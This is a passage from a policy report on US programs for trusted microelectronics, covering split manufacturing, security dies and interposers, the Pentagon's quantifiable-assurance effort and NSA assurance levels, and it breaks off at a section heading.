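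STAMP led to at least one named use. In April 2024 Lockheed Martin (2024) announced that it would build an electronic defense system around MCP2 for the Navy's MH-60R helicopter. The system would detect and identify threats while using less space and power. Lockheed planned 18 months of integration, which would have ended around October 2025, and then production through the helicopter program.

A second project, STEAM PIPE, pays contractors to develop their own chiplets. NSTXL's *Strategic Transition of Microelectronics to Accelerate Modernization* lists seven awards from March 2024, including to Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Marvell's government business and Xilinx. BAE Systems (2024) received $22 million and said the whole American defense industry would be able to use the resulting chiplets. This is closer to a security die maker's position, because the die comes from a company that is neither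 the host's designer nor its usual supplier. BAE mentions electronic warfare as a use, but not security functions.

No public source appears to confirm that any aircraft or other weapon in service contains a SHIP package. Military programs are slow and often secret, so BAE or Lockheed may have got further than they have announced. SHIP has done better as a commercial product. Altera still offers the series, with other companies' converters joined to its FPGAs by EMIB and AIB, and any qualified customer can design with it.

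### Intel sells most of Altera

Altera, the FPGA business that designed MCP1, belonged entirely to Intel when SHIP began. In April 2025 Intel agreed to sell 51 percent of it to Silver Lake, a private equity firm, in a deal that valued Altera at $8.75 billion. Intel wanted to focus on its core business and strengthen its finances. Altera (2025) announced that the sale had closed in September, with Intel keeping 49 percent. Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel’s Altera* (2025) reported that MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, had joined the purchase.

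The Pentagon had faced a similar situation when IBM handed its chip plants to an Abu Dhabi-owned company. This time the supply does not seem to have suffered. In June 2026 Altera introduced MCP4, which it described as a product of the SHIP work, and said the silicon would be made in the United States on the Intel 7 process. MCP4 was still at the engineering-sample stage, when customers use early units for design work.

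The sale changed whom a buyer has to trust. For MCP1, Intel was responsible for the FPGA's design, its manufacture and the finished package. For MCP4, Altera designs the FPGA under new majority owners. Intel makes the silicon and presumably still assembles the package, since EMIB is its technology. Splitting the work could make it harder for one company to tamper unnoticed, if each checks the other. But a defect or a back door could now come from either company, and the Pentagon's influence over Intel no longer extends automatically to the FPGA's designer.

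## Split manufacturing and trusted layers on untrusted chips

SHIP connected outside dies to a host chip, but as far as is publicly known, none of those dies was designed to check the host. Three research projects have come closer. In the first, which used split manufacturing, a trusted plant finished chips that an untrusted foundry had begun. The second designed a trusted die to sit on top of an ordinary processor, and the third designed a trusted interposer to go underneath untrusted chiplets. Only the first seems to have produced working chips. The Pentagon ran none of the three projects.

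### Transistors from one foundry, wiring from another

A chip's transistors sit beneath layers of metal wiring that connect them into a circuit. One foundry normally makes both. In split manufacturing, an untrusted foundry with an advanced process makes the transistors and the lowest wires, then ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted plant, which adds the remaining layers.

In the summer of 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC), a program to develop this method. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2013) explains that the top foundries were by then abroad or foreign-owned. The Trusted Foundry program avoided those foundries, whereas IARPA wanted to use them.

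*Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, a briefing for possible bidders (Polla 2011), set a goal of "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuitry. The untrusted foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and the trusted plant one to eight. Sandia National Laboratories would coordinate the designs for both, and the contractors would test the results. IARPA planned four years of work, starting at about 130 nm and moving toward 22 nm.

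This plan is meant to guard against a dishonest foundry that copies a design, works out its purpose or adds something to it. The buyer still has to trust the designers, Sandia and the wiring plant. The foundry sees the transistors but not most of the connections between them, so it has trouble deciding where a back door would be useful. Polla also expected that an added circuit might never receive power, since the trusted plant would lay the later wires.

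How much split manufacturing hides from the foundry depends on which wiring layer the split follows. The lowest wires are about as fine as the transistors, so a plant that takes over after the first layer needs nearly the same equipment as the foundry it is supposed to replace. An older plant can make the wider wires in higher layers, but splitting there shows the foundry more of the circuit. Polla planned to split after the first or second layer. In *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019), the foundry usually makes the first three.

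Split manufacturing does not supervise a chip while it runs. When a processor core reads data from a memory elsewhere on the chip, the address travels from the core's transistors up through the foundry's short wires, across the chip on the trusted plant's longer wires, and down to the memory. The trusted wires determine where the signal can go, but they cannot block a request.

### What the foundry can still work out

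The foundry can guess many of the missing connections from where the parts sit, which researchers call a proximity attack. Layout software tends to put connected parts close together because short wires are faster, so a missing wire probably joins loose ends that lie near each other. Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues write in *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2022) that various attacks have challenged the method's promise of security. They propose locking the circuit in the foundry's layers and unlocking it in the trusted wiring.

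Other defenses make the layout less informative. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* describes grouping logic gates of the same type, so that a gate's neighbors reveal less about its connections, and moving more wires up into the trusted layers. Both depart from the layout the software would produce for speed and size, and the university says the trade-off between cost and security is limiting adoption. Polla had foreseen that a completely uniform grid of transistors would reveal nothing about the design but would make the finished chip considerably worse.

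### What became of TIC

IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, an archived program page, lists seven main contractors, including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon, and refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. It has no information on whether anyone reached 22 nm or how the method affected area, speed or power. The targets in Polla's slides give some idea of the expected penalty. The example goal for density was more than 50 percent at 130 nm, rising to 100 percent by the last phase.

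Engineers have made split chips. SemiWiki reprints the abstract of a 2014 conference paper with measurements from test chips made at 130 nm, the process size at which TIC was to start. The abstract has no information on who paid for the chips. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* cites successful demonstrations on complex designs, including a type of FPGA.

A working group from industry and government reviewed split fabrication for the National Defense Industrial Association. Someone from Sandia, the laboratory that was to coordinate TIC's designs, chaired the subcommittee on the method. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) concludes that split fabrication would not be practical for production in the near future. The two plants have to align their masks precisely and use materials that stick together and tolerate the same heat. Every new pair of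 plants in effect creates a new manufacturing process, which someone has to develop and qualify. The foundries would also have to license some of their most sensitive information to each other.

Customers expect a manufacturing process to come with ready-made circuit blocks that already work on it. The group cites an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing these blocks for TSMC alone. A split process used by a few government customers could not attract spending on that scale.

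A year later, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) recommended split fabrication anyway, with a wiring plant that the government would own and run. The institute wanted a backup in case GlobalFoundries left the Trusted Foundry program, and it argued that such a plant could work with any commercial foundry. That may be possible, but the working group had found that each new pairing needs its own development, so the government could not switch foundries as quickly as a backup requires. The institute had made a similar recommendation in 2015 and complained that the Pentagon had not carried out all of its advice. The department has since stayed with GlobalFoundries.

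### A trusted die on top of the processor

A group from the University of California and the Naval Postgraduate School proposed leaving the commercial chip whole and adding a second die. *Trustworthy System Security through 3-D Integrated Hardware* (Huffmire, Valamehr and colleagues, 2008) describes adding security to ordinary hardware after its manufacture, only for customers who need it. In later papers, the group called the ordinary processor the computation plane and the security die on top of it the control plane. Tiny vertical wires, or posts, connect the two.

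The idea of putting security features on a separate die, called a control plane, came from economics. Few customers will pay for unusual security features, so a processor maker that builds them in will lose sales to a cheaper competitor. With a separate die, the maker can sell everyone the same processor and add the control plane only for customers who want more security. Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, in *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*, suggest that a trusted foundry could make the control plane on a 500 nm process even if the processor used 90 nm.

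The processor maker has to do more than leave bare contacts, because adding a die on top cannot cut a wire underneath. The processor needs small switches that the control plane can operate. Without a control plane, resistors hold the switches in their normal position and the processor behaves like any other. Huffmire and colleagues define five operations:

| Operation | Effect on a signal in the processor | Posts needed |
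|---|---|---|
| Tapping | The control plane receives a copy | 2 |
| Disabling | The signal stops | 1 |
| Rerouting | The signal goes only to the control plane | 3 |
| Inserting | The control plane adds a signal of its own | 2 |
| Overriding | The control plane replaces the signal | 3 |

A security chip elsewhere on the circuit board could not do this, since it can access only the signals that come out of the processor's pins. SHIELD's dielet could access even less, because it had no wire to its host.

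#### A memory request under the control plane

Valamehr, Tiwari and colleagues (2010), in *Hardware Assistance for Trustworthy Systems through 3-D Integration*, worked out one use in detail. Programs on a processor often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A spy program can fill the cache, wait for another program to run, and see which of its own entries have disappeared. The pattern can reveal parts of the other program's encryption key. Their control plane prevents this by reserving parts of the cache:

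1. A program asks to read or write an address. The control plane taps the address and learns which program is asking.
2. It looks up the part of the cache that the request would use. For each part, it keeps a record of whether a program has locked it, and which one.
3. If the part is unlocked or belongs to the same program, the control plane lets the cache replace the old data as usual.
4. If another program has locked it, the control plane overrides the signal that would allow the replacement. The request still goes through, but the locked data stays and the new data does not take its place.

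Programs lock parts of the cache with special read and write instructions, so software has to cooperate as well.

The estimated overhead was low. The monitor would need fewer than 100 posts on one ARM processor. In circuit synthesis, a simple cache ran at about 151 million cycles a second with or without the monitor. The monitor could run at 217 million by itself, which left enough time for a signal to travel up to the control plane. In simulation, locking a quarter of a 32-kilobyte cache slowed standard test programs by 0.2 percent on average.

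*A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development* (Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues, 2013) estimated that 128 general-purpose connection points would add about 4.5 percent to the area of a small processor, and proportionally less to a large one. Every buyer would get these circuits, even those who didn't want a control plane, so the processor maker would bear a small cost for the benefit of a few customers. The researchers expected stacking to use less power than a separate security chip on the circuit board, but they extrapolated this from other people's figures.

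The group does not seem to have stacked any dies. It simulated the switches and tested several control planes on FPGA boards. On one board, every memory address had one of four secrecy levels, and the control plane made the processor skip any instruction above the running program's level. The test program was about ten instructions long. The 2013 paper leaves manufacturing a prototype to future work, and a grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes the evidence as detailed simulations and design prototypes.

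The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the work through three grants, one of which Grantome lists at $436,221 for 2010 to 2014. The work was not a defense program, although the Naval Postgraduate School belongs to the US Navy.

#### Flawed processors and sabotaged ones

Huffmire and colleagues asked whether a control plane could provide useful security on top of an untrustworthy processor, meaning one that has accidental design flaws or runs malicious software. Their answer was "a definite yes." They excluded malicious circuitry because it could defeat the control plane's own protections.

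Even if the processor is trustworthy, the control plane must not depend on it. The processor can cut off any power routed through it and read or change any messages sent through it. Heat is harder to avoid in a stack, since software could run the processor hard enough to overheat both dies. A temperature sensor could shut the chip down before it melted, but that would also stop the control plane. Huffmire and colleagues suggest giving the control plane its own computing circuits and designing it so that it never has to wait for a response from the processor.

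In 2013, Valamehr and colleagues wrote that it was not yet possible to add a layer to a processor "riddled with malicious inclusions" and hope for a highly trustworthy result. They thought the control plane could possibly be used to look for malicious circuitry, but that the technology was very immature. Michael Bilzor, a member of the group, had proposed a monitor for that purpose in 2011, according to a publication list from UC Santa Barbara.

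### A trusted interposer under untrusted chiplets

Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues at New York University (NYU) and its Abu Dhabi campus started from the opposite assumption, that every chiplet may be malicious. In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), they put all the security circuits in the interposer, along with the shared connections between chiplets. An interposer that contains working circuits as well as wires is called an active interposer. Other groups had already made active interposers, but adding security circuits to one was new.

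The chiplets in this design may contain hidden circuits, run hostile software or both. They may try to impersonate other chiplets or to read, change or divert their messages. The design depends on the honesty of whoever designs and makes the interposer, assembles the package and operates the finished system. It does not cover anything that happens entirely inside a chiplet.

#### A memory request through the interposer

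The example system has 64 small ARM processor cores in four chiplets and four memory chiplets that they share. *2.5D Root of Trust*, the group's fuller paper from 2020, describes what happens when a core wants to read or write one of the memories:

1. The request passes from the chiplet into the interposer through a tiny metal bump.
2. A circuit in the interposer attaches an identity number to it. The number belongs to that connection, and the chiplet cannot change it.
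3. The shared connection takes the request to a monitor that stands in front of the memory.
4. The monitor compares the identity, the address and the type of access with a list of permissions. It refuses anything that the list does not allow.
5. The monitor can also compare data that a core wants to write with a list of forbidden values, such as a secret key. This adds one clock cycle.
6. An approved request goes on to the memory. The monitor drops a refused one, sends the core an error message and alerts a small trusted processor in the interposer.

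The monitor takes the same time to approve or refuse a request and gives the same error message for every refusal, so a hostile core can't use the timing or the message to find out which addresses another core is using. In one simulation, the cores divided up a signal-processing calculation, and the monitor stopped a malicious core from overwriting another's result.

#### Area, speed and power

Both papers give costs for complete layouts. The delay in the table is that of the slowest path, which limits the clock speed.

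| Version | Interposer process | Delay | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no security | 65 nm | 10.5 ns | 347 mW |
| 2019, with security | 65 nm | 12.6 ns | 396 mW |
| 2019, with security | 90 nm | 17.2 ns | 450 mW |
| 2020, no security | 90 nm | 9.7 ns | 266 mW |
| 2020, with security | 90 nm | 9.8 ns | 301 mW |

In the 2020 version, security adds about 1 percent to the delay and 13 percent to the power. The 2019 figures show 64 percent more delay for the 90 nm interposer, but that comparison also includes the move to an older process. The secure 90 nm design also became 43 percent faster between the two versions. The circuits take up 9 percent more area but need no extra silicon, because the chiplets on top determine the interposer's size and it had unused space.

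These overheads would grow in a larger system. Each monitor could hold 16 address rules and 16 data rules, and doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of the overheads. The whole interposer measured about 6 square millimeters, less than a hundredth of the area of a large accelerator die. Each memory could receive 32 bits per clock cycle, or about 3 billion bits a second, while one AIB interface of the kind in SHIP's packages can move almost 300 times as much. Checking every request at an accelerator's speed might be possible, but NYU's figures are weak evidence for it.

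The 2020 paper also considers leaving the interposer as plain wiring and putting the security circuits in a separate chiplet, which is the arrangement closest to a security die. The group decided against it because sending all the traffic through that chiplet would slow the system down. The plain interposer would also need a trusted manufacturer, since a wire that went around the security chiplet would defeat it. A buyer who wants a separate die to check traffic therefore has to secure both the die and the interposer.

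Nobody appears to have made the NYU design in silicon. The group simulated the circuits, laid them out with commercial design software and released the code it was free to share, leaving the full software for later. The money came from NYU's cybersecurity center, a research fund at the Abu Dhabi campus and a university fellowship. The group mentions DARPA's CHIPS program as a good match for its assumptions, but this was a university project, not a defense program.

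### Inside the chip and outside it

NYU's design strongly supports part of the claim that a trusted layer can control an untrusted chip. If a chiplet can send and receive data only through the interposer, the interposer can keep it from reading memory that the rules put off limits, even if its maker designed it to be hostile. The chiplet may still stop working or waste time on refused requests.

The rules are reliable between chiplets but not between cores that share a chiplet. The identity number belongs to a connection, not a core, so a maliciously designed chiplet could send one core's request through another core's connection, and the interposer would attach the wrong identity. The cores could also pass data to each other without using the interposer.

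A chiplet could also leak secrets through permitted traffic. The data check looks for particular values, so the chiplet could evade it by flipping every bit of a secret key before writing it out. It could instead hide a message in the timing of permitted requests. NYU's papers do not address such side channels, although the 2019 paper suggests adding sensors that might detect some of them.

A chiplet can also write a wrong answer to memory it has permission to use. The 2020 paper acknowledges that its memory protections cannot catch this and suggests repeating the calculation on several chips and taking the majority result. That can work, but it requires more hardware, and the chips must not all contain the same sabotage. Some proposed guarantee processors for AI chips would similarly recompute part of the accelerator's work.

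The control plane's posts reach signals inside the processor, so it could detect some activity that the interposer misses. But a dishonest processor maker could connect a tap to a circuit that produces harmless-looking signals, or build a second path around a switch. A monitor outside the chip doesn't rely on the maker's honesty as an internal one does, but it can observe only the chip's traffic.

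Both designs also assume that the system's owner wants the protection. The NYU group expects a trusted operator to load the rules and does not consider attacks by malicious users. The California and Navy researchers do not consider physical tampering, and they assume that the customer chooses to buy the control plane. An owner who wanted to defeat either layer could heat it, probe it or interfere with its power, and neither group tested its design against such attacks.

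## Quantifiable assurance: evidence in place of vetted factories

Besides using a trusted layer to restrain an uninspected chip, a buyer can try to check the chip itself and the records of how it was made. The Pentagon calls this quantifiable assurance, and turned to it because its accredited plants had fallen behind the best commercial ones. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023), the briefing from the Air Force's panel of 27 experts, found no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nm.

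Advocates often call the approach "zero trust", a term from computer security that means checking every user and device rather than trusting any of them because of its location. Nobody can check everything about a modern chip, so for chips the term describes a goal. Leef (2022), in *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design*, a talk he gave after moving from DARPA to Microsoft, called zero-trust design and manufacture a "great aspirational goal" but warned that security reduces speed and uses more silicon area and power.

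### Taking finished chips apart

In 2007 DARPA started the TRUST in Integrated Circuits program to find out whether a buyer could check a chip from an unvetted source after manufacture. One method was to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph each layer, reconstruct the circuit with software and compare it with the original design. DARPA tested its contractors on chips in which other engineers had hidden malicious circuits. In a later program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), DARPA looked for ways to work out what a chip does without destroying it, and to estimate its working life from a few samples.

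Neither program's detection rates seem to be public, so it is hard to judge how well the methods worked. IRIS produced at least one usable tool, an infrared laser microscope that SRI International developed and the Navy's laboratory at Crane received in 2014. Any such tool has to find very small changes. According to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), "a handful of rogue transistors" could in principle undermine a device that contains several chips.

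The most thorough inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample and has to decide how large it should be. Suppose that someone has altered 1 percent of a large lot and that the laboratory always recognizes an altered chip. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99 percent chance of being clean, and the chance that all *n* chips in the sample are clean is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, that number has to be 0.05 or less:

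0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The buyer therefore has to destroy 299 chips. If all of them are clean, the buyer knows that this test would have exposed a lot with 1 percent altered chips 19 times out of 20. This does not mean the lot has a 95 percent chance of being clean, because that chance also depends on how likely tampering was in the first place.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. The buyer has to choose the samples at random, because a dishonest supplier could hand over only unaltered ones. The laboratory needs a reliable reference design, or it may mistake a back door for part of the original circuit. It also has to recognize every alteration it examines. If it catches only half, the buyer needs 598 samples.

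The last assumption is that the alterations affect more than a few units. If a saboteur changes ten chips in a lot of 100,000, a sample of 299 has about a 3 percent chance of including at least one. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the buyer would have to destroy about 26,000 chips.

How many chips an attacker alters depends partly on where the attacker works. A changed photomask puts the same alteration on every chip it prints, so a thorough inspection of one chip could reveal it. Someone who packages or ships chips can swap only ten of them. Inspecting a sample is therefore much more likely to catch a dishonest mask shop or foundry than a dishonest packager with a particular target.

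### The navigation chip that needed an exception

The Pentagon's present method grew out of one chip for jam-resistant satellite navigation, whose paperwork took years. Coleman reports that neither the accredited plants nor those that complied with export-control rules could make a chip that met the program's performance needs. The program asked to be exempted from the accreditation requirement, and senior officials refused.

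Its managers then assembled evidence that they could protect the chip in other ways. They argued that a design with no military features should not fall under export controls on weapons. The maker would produce an apparently ordinary chip, and the military would load the sensitive functions afterward. The State Department agreed that the chips were not controlled as manufactured, and the Pentagon approved the security plan as a pilot. The process took more than two years. By Coleman's account, over 80 percent of the plan overlapped with draft rules the Pentagon later wrote for other custom chips.

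Incomplete design files also weakened the plan. The program required contractors to hand over all design information for independent review, but licenses and nondisclosure agreements kept some purchased circuit blocks out of the files. Without those blocks, reviewers could not fully rebuild and verify the design, and a laboratory would lack part of the reference it needed to check a finished chip.

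### From threats to evidence

The idea of starting from threats was older than the navigation chip. The Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) describes how military intelligence reviewed the supply chains of critical components so that planners could decide where protection was worthwhile. Quantifiable assurance turns this into a routine for each custom chip:

1. Officials judge how much harm would follow if the whole weapon or system failed or an enemy took control of it.
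2. Engineers work out how much the system depends on the chip.
3. They list the attacks that someone could make during design, fabrication, assembly, test and delivery, and drop those too difficult or too weak to matter for that chip.
4. For each remaining attack, they choose a safeguard and collect evidence that it worked.
5. They record any threat that the evidence does not cover, and the program's managers decide whether to accept the risk.

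Much of the evidence already exists, because an advanced factory measures its wafers constantly to keep defects down. Coleman suggests that an independent reviewer could, for example, check those records for unexplained delays, which might have given someone time to tamper with a batch, or for different handling of one customer's wafers. Production counts could also reveal that a foundry had made extra copies. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an IBM presenter at a January 2026 NIST session described a non-destructive security method that uses data collected during fabrication.

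Quantifiable assurance works best in a highly automated plant. Coleman expects it to add little at older factories, where people still do much of the work and there is less data to examine. The Pentagon's two approaches therefore suit different plants, because accreditation is available mainly at older ones and the newest produce the most data.

### Three levels of assurance

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) is a network of Pentagon organizations that look for weaknesses in military hardware and software. Its hardware laboratories include the NSA, Crane and laboratories of the Air Force and Army, according to NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024). In July 2022 the center defined three levels of hardware assurance in NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022). The level depends on what would happen if the system failed, and it determines which attacks the chip's makers have to guard against:

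| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the system fails | The government loses some capability, but essential operations continue | The consequences are grave, but backups can take over | The consequences are extremely grave and may threaten the government's existence |
| Access the attacker needs | One easy point, such as an American without a clearance or a foreign-owned supplier | One difficult point, such as an American with a clearance, or several easy ones | Several difficult points |
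| Technology | Public tools and research | Methods not yet public but unlikely to fail | Methods that a known adversary could feasibly develop |
| Effort | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 work-years | A national program |
| Effect | Disables the system or takes control of it | Plants a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Attacker's control | Can choose the target and time | Cannot choose which systems it affects | Little control over the outcome |

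The first three attack ratings (access, technology and effort) measure how hard an attack is to carry out, and the last two measure how useful it is. Each level includes the attacks from the levels below it. Level 1 covers easy, useful attacks, which an adversary is most likely to try, while level 3 adds attacks that are very hard to carry out or hard to aim.

Suppose an engineer without a clearance uses ordinary design software to add a circuit that shuts a radar down on command. The attack needs only one easy point of access and gives the attacker full control, so even a level 1 program must guard against it. If only an engineer with a clearance could add the circuit, the attack would belong at level 2. A change in the factory that makes all the chips wear out early, at a time nobody can choose, would belong at level 3, because the attacker might gain little from it.

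A chip can have a lower assurance level than the system around it. For example, in a level 3 aircraft, a chip whose loss would cause only partial degradation can be level 2. But the NSA warns against judging a part by how simple it seems, because sabotaging a basic chip that distributes power could be catastrophic. It also says that no component should have a lower level than any other component it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection with.

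Under this rule, if a level 3 security die has an unfiltered connection to a commercial host chip, the host needs level 3 assurance too, and the buyer loses much of the benefit of keeping the two separate. SHIELD's dielet largely avoided this problem because it had no wire to its host. A filter such as the monitors in NYU's interposer might also help, provided that the security die did not rely on any information from the host.

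The NSA expects programs to reach assurance level 1 with commercial technology. Levels 2 and 3 may require government-owned circuit designs or specialized screening, and a level 3 program will probably have to work directly with JFAC's laboratories.

### The reports of August 2026

The 2022 report defined the levels but left the specific safeguards to later guides. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* shows that the agency had FPGA guides for all three levels by May 2024. For custom chips, the NSA didn't release a catalog of threats and a level 1 guide to best practices until August 25, 2026, and guides for levels 2 and 3 are still to come. The 2022 report also anticipated guides for off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of what the Pentagon buys, but none is on the NSA's list.

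The catalog sorts threats into 18 categories, each grouping attacks that share features and remedies. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* lists design requirements, computer systems, design software and licensed circuit blocks among the categories. Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, describes a range that extends through wafer manufacture, testing, cutting and packaging to the user's manual. This range is much wider than the factory, the focus of the Trusted Foundry program.

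The level 1 guide rates threats by the same five factors as the 2022 report (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). It offers several safeguards, so a program can choose those that suit its chip. According to Rambus, they include limits on who can change a design, reviews of licensed blocks, and tests that each design file must pass before engineers accept it.

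Rambus reports that under the new guide, a program must still use accredited suppliers for custom chips unless it requests a waiver, and should collect further evidence for any step outside the accredited chain. In May 2020 the Pentagon's modernization chief wanted evidence to replace accredited suppliers, but six years later it mostly covers the steps they don't.

The guide mainly covers packages with a single die, although parts of it may also apply to multi-chip packages and stacked dies. A designer who wanted to put a security die beside a commercial processor could use the guide to assess the die, but would find little help in assessing the finished package. That gap may close, since NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists guidance for chiplets and AI hardware among the priorities of a January 2026 NIST workshop.

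### A trial with three chips

The Pentagon tested a draft of the custom-chip rules in Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP), a program led by Microsoft and separate from Intel's RAMP-C. BAE Systems contributed two designs, including a microprocessor for spacecraft, and Raytheon contributed a chiplet that transmits and receives digital data. The teams began in November 2021, sent their designs to Intel and GlobalFoundries in December 2022, and had finished wafers by May 2023.

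Coleman reports that the designers and foundries already collected all the data that level 1 required except the country of origin, and that both foundries gave the government what it asked for. The reviewers also found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design phase.

Getting the data into a usable form was harder. People compiled much of it by hand, in formats that varied from company to company. Some licenses allowed only named individuals to see a circuit block, and some software vendors wanted a nondisclosure agreement before anyone could view their tools' output. Reviewers then had to search an enormous volume of records for small signs of tampering. They treated every threat as equally serious because nobody had yet estimated how likely each one was.

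The published results don't seem to include a blind test like the ones DARPA ran for TRUST. Such a test would show how often reviewers could find a planted attack in the records. Without one, the pilot is good evidence that companies can supply the data but weaker evidence that the data would expose a saboteur.

The pilot also left out packaging, which the panel considered one of the riskiest steps. Coleman rates the danger to a custom chip's integrity as high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, but medium-low in making masks and wafers. The panel thought an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter an advanced manufacturing process undetected, and advised the Pentagon to spend its money on other steps. Evidence on packaging is still limited, since the assurance analysis of Intel's MCP1 had only just begun in 2023.

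The panel's low rating for wafer fabrication is reasonable if the foundry is honest and wants to catch intruders, but less reassuring if the foundry's managers are the adversary, since they control the measurements that would reveal a change. IARPA designed its split manufacturing program for that case.

### Depending on the manufacturer

Evidence about how a chip was made has to come from the companies that made it. Coleman concedes that the method's success depends on whether foundries are willing to share data, and foundries outside the United States would have to share it too. The Pentagon has little leverage, because its orders are small and, as the National Academies found, leading chip companies sometimes avoid its business. A foundry that did agree could still omit or falsify a suspicious record.

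The National Academies also found that "a comprehensive approach is lacking" in the Pentagon's dealings with commercial suppliers, even with quantifiable assurance and the Trusted Foundry program together. Coleman criticized the Pentagon for not defining what success would look like or how much the method would cost, and for having the equivalent of about four full-time staff working on its pilot programs, including SHIP. Both reviews still advised the department to continue, and the Academies added that the department would have to accept more risk than in the past.

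Coleman objects to the name as well, because assurance "cannot be measured or quantified". The sampling calculation produces a number, but only for one kind of alteration and under stated assumptions, and there is no sound way to combine that number with a review of design files into a single score. The panel preferred an "assurance case", a written argument for a claim about a chip, including the evidence and assumptions behind it. A reader who rejects an assumption can then see which conclusions depend on it.

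Defenders of quantifiable assurance can reply that accreditation also depends on cooperation. A supplier must admit auditors and keep honest records, and it can leave the business, as IBM did. Coleman also writes that the Trusted Foundry program assumes, without verifying, that good commercial practice protects a chip's integrity, and that nobody can prove that cleared workers have not tampered with the process. The NSA acknowledged in 2022 that the government had no specific way to assess whether a person might commit sabotage. It suggested redundancy as an equally valid safeguard, so that security does not depend on any one person's honesty.

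This reply shows that accreditation has the same weakness, but it does not remove the weakness from quantifiable assurance. One advantage of records over clearances is that a second reviewer can compare them with test results and with chips taken apart in a laboratory. A dishonest foundry would have to make its false records agree with all of these. The reviewer can make this comparison only if the foundry releases the records, and the comparison can't protect a secret design from the people who handle it.

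Foundries might cooperate more readily if larger customers wanted the same evidence. At the NIST session in January 2026, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud companies have to verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone. Their orders matter far more to an advanced foundry than the Pentagon's do. If cloud companies made manufacturing records a condition of purchase, the Pentagon could ask for data that foundries were already preparing for them.

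## The programs compared: who was trusted, who paid and what was adopted

So far, the US government has paid for most of the work on trusted chips, and few of the results have reached regular use. Cloud companies could give foundries a commercial reason to document their security. The table compares the main programs and research projects. The verifier is whoever decides whether a chip or its supplier passes.

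| Program | Designer | Foundry | Key holder | Integrator | Verifier | Security part wired to host? | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Foundry | Military contractors | Accredited plants, mainly IBM's, later GlobalFoundries' | No key | Accredited packagers | DMEA, which judges the supplier | No security part | In use since 2004 |
| SHIELD | SRI; Northrop Grumman | TSMC; GlobalFoundries | Server operator | Chipmaker, packager or SHIELD facility | Server operator | No | Working prototypes |
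| SHIP (MCP1) | Intel and a converter company | Intel and probably GlobalFoundries | Not public | Intel | Intel; Pentagon review begun | No separate security die known | On sale; no confirmed use in the field |
| Quantifiable assurance | Military contractors | Intel and GlobalFoundries in the pilot | Varies by chip | Left out of the pilot | Pentagon reviewers | No security part | Pilot and first guide |
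| Split manufacturing (TIC) | Contractors, with Sandia | Untrusted foundry, then trusted wiring plant | No key | Trusted wiring plant | Contractors | Yes, as layers of the same chip | Test chips exist; TIC's own results not public |
| 3-D control plane | University and Navy researchers | Trusted plant (proposed) | No key | Nobody yet | The control plane | Yes | Simulation and FPGA tests |
| NYU interposer | NYU researchers | Trusted plant (proposed) | No key | Trusted assembler (proposed) | The interposer | Yes | Layout and simulation |

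No one is publicly known to have built a separate security die and wired it to another company's chip. SRI and Northrop built a security die but did not wire it to another chip. Intel wired in other companies' dies, but those dies only process data.

### Trust moved to other people

All of these programs required the buyer to trust someone. With SHIELD, the buyer did not have to trust distributors but had to trust whoever kept the keys. Split manufacturing shifted some of the buyer's dependence from the foundry to the wiring plant. Coleman describes accreditation as trusting humans and quantifiable assurance as trusting data, but people at the company under review produce most of that data.

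Moving trust can still be worthwhile if the new party is easier to check or has less reason to cheat. The NYU interposer does well by that standard in theory, because it could be made at an older plant that a government can already vet. SHIELD's result is mixed. It moved trust from a long chain of handlers to a few organizations, but a dishonest server operator could do far more damage than a dishonest distributor.

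The Trusted Foundry program did less well by the same standard, because it concentrated on fabrication, which Coleman's panel rated among the safer stages. The panel found that, for custom chips, the Pentagon has the most influence over the riskiest stages, such as design and configuration. The Pentagon could therefore have reduced its risk more by supervising its own contractors than by vetting a factory. This approach doesn't help with off-the-shelf chips, because the Pentagon has no say in how companies make them.

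DARPA does not seem to have expected one program to cover every stage of a chip's life. Bernstein and colleagues list nine stages, from design to use, and present SHIELD and the two earlier inspection programs, TRUST and IRIS, as DARPA's remedies. Using all three would cover more stages, but the buyer would have to trust the inspection laboratories as well as SHIELD's server operator.

### Buyer and verifier on the same side

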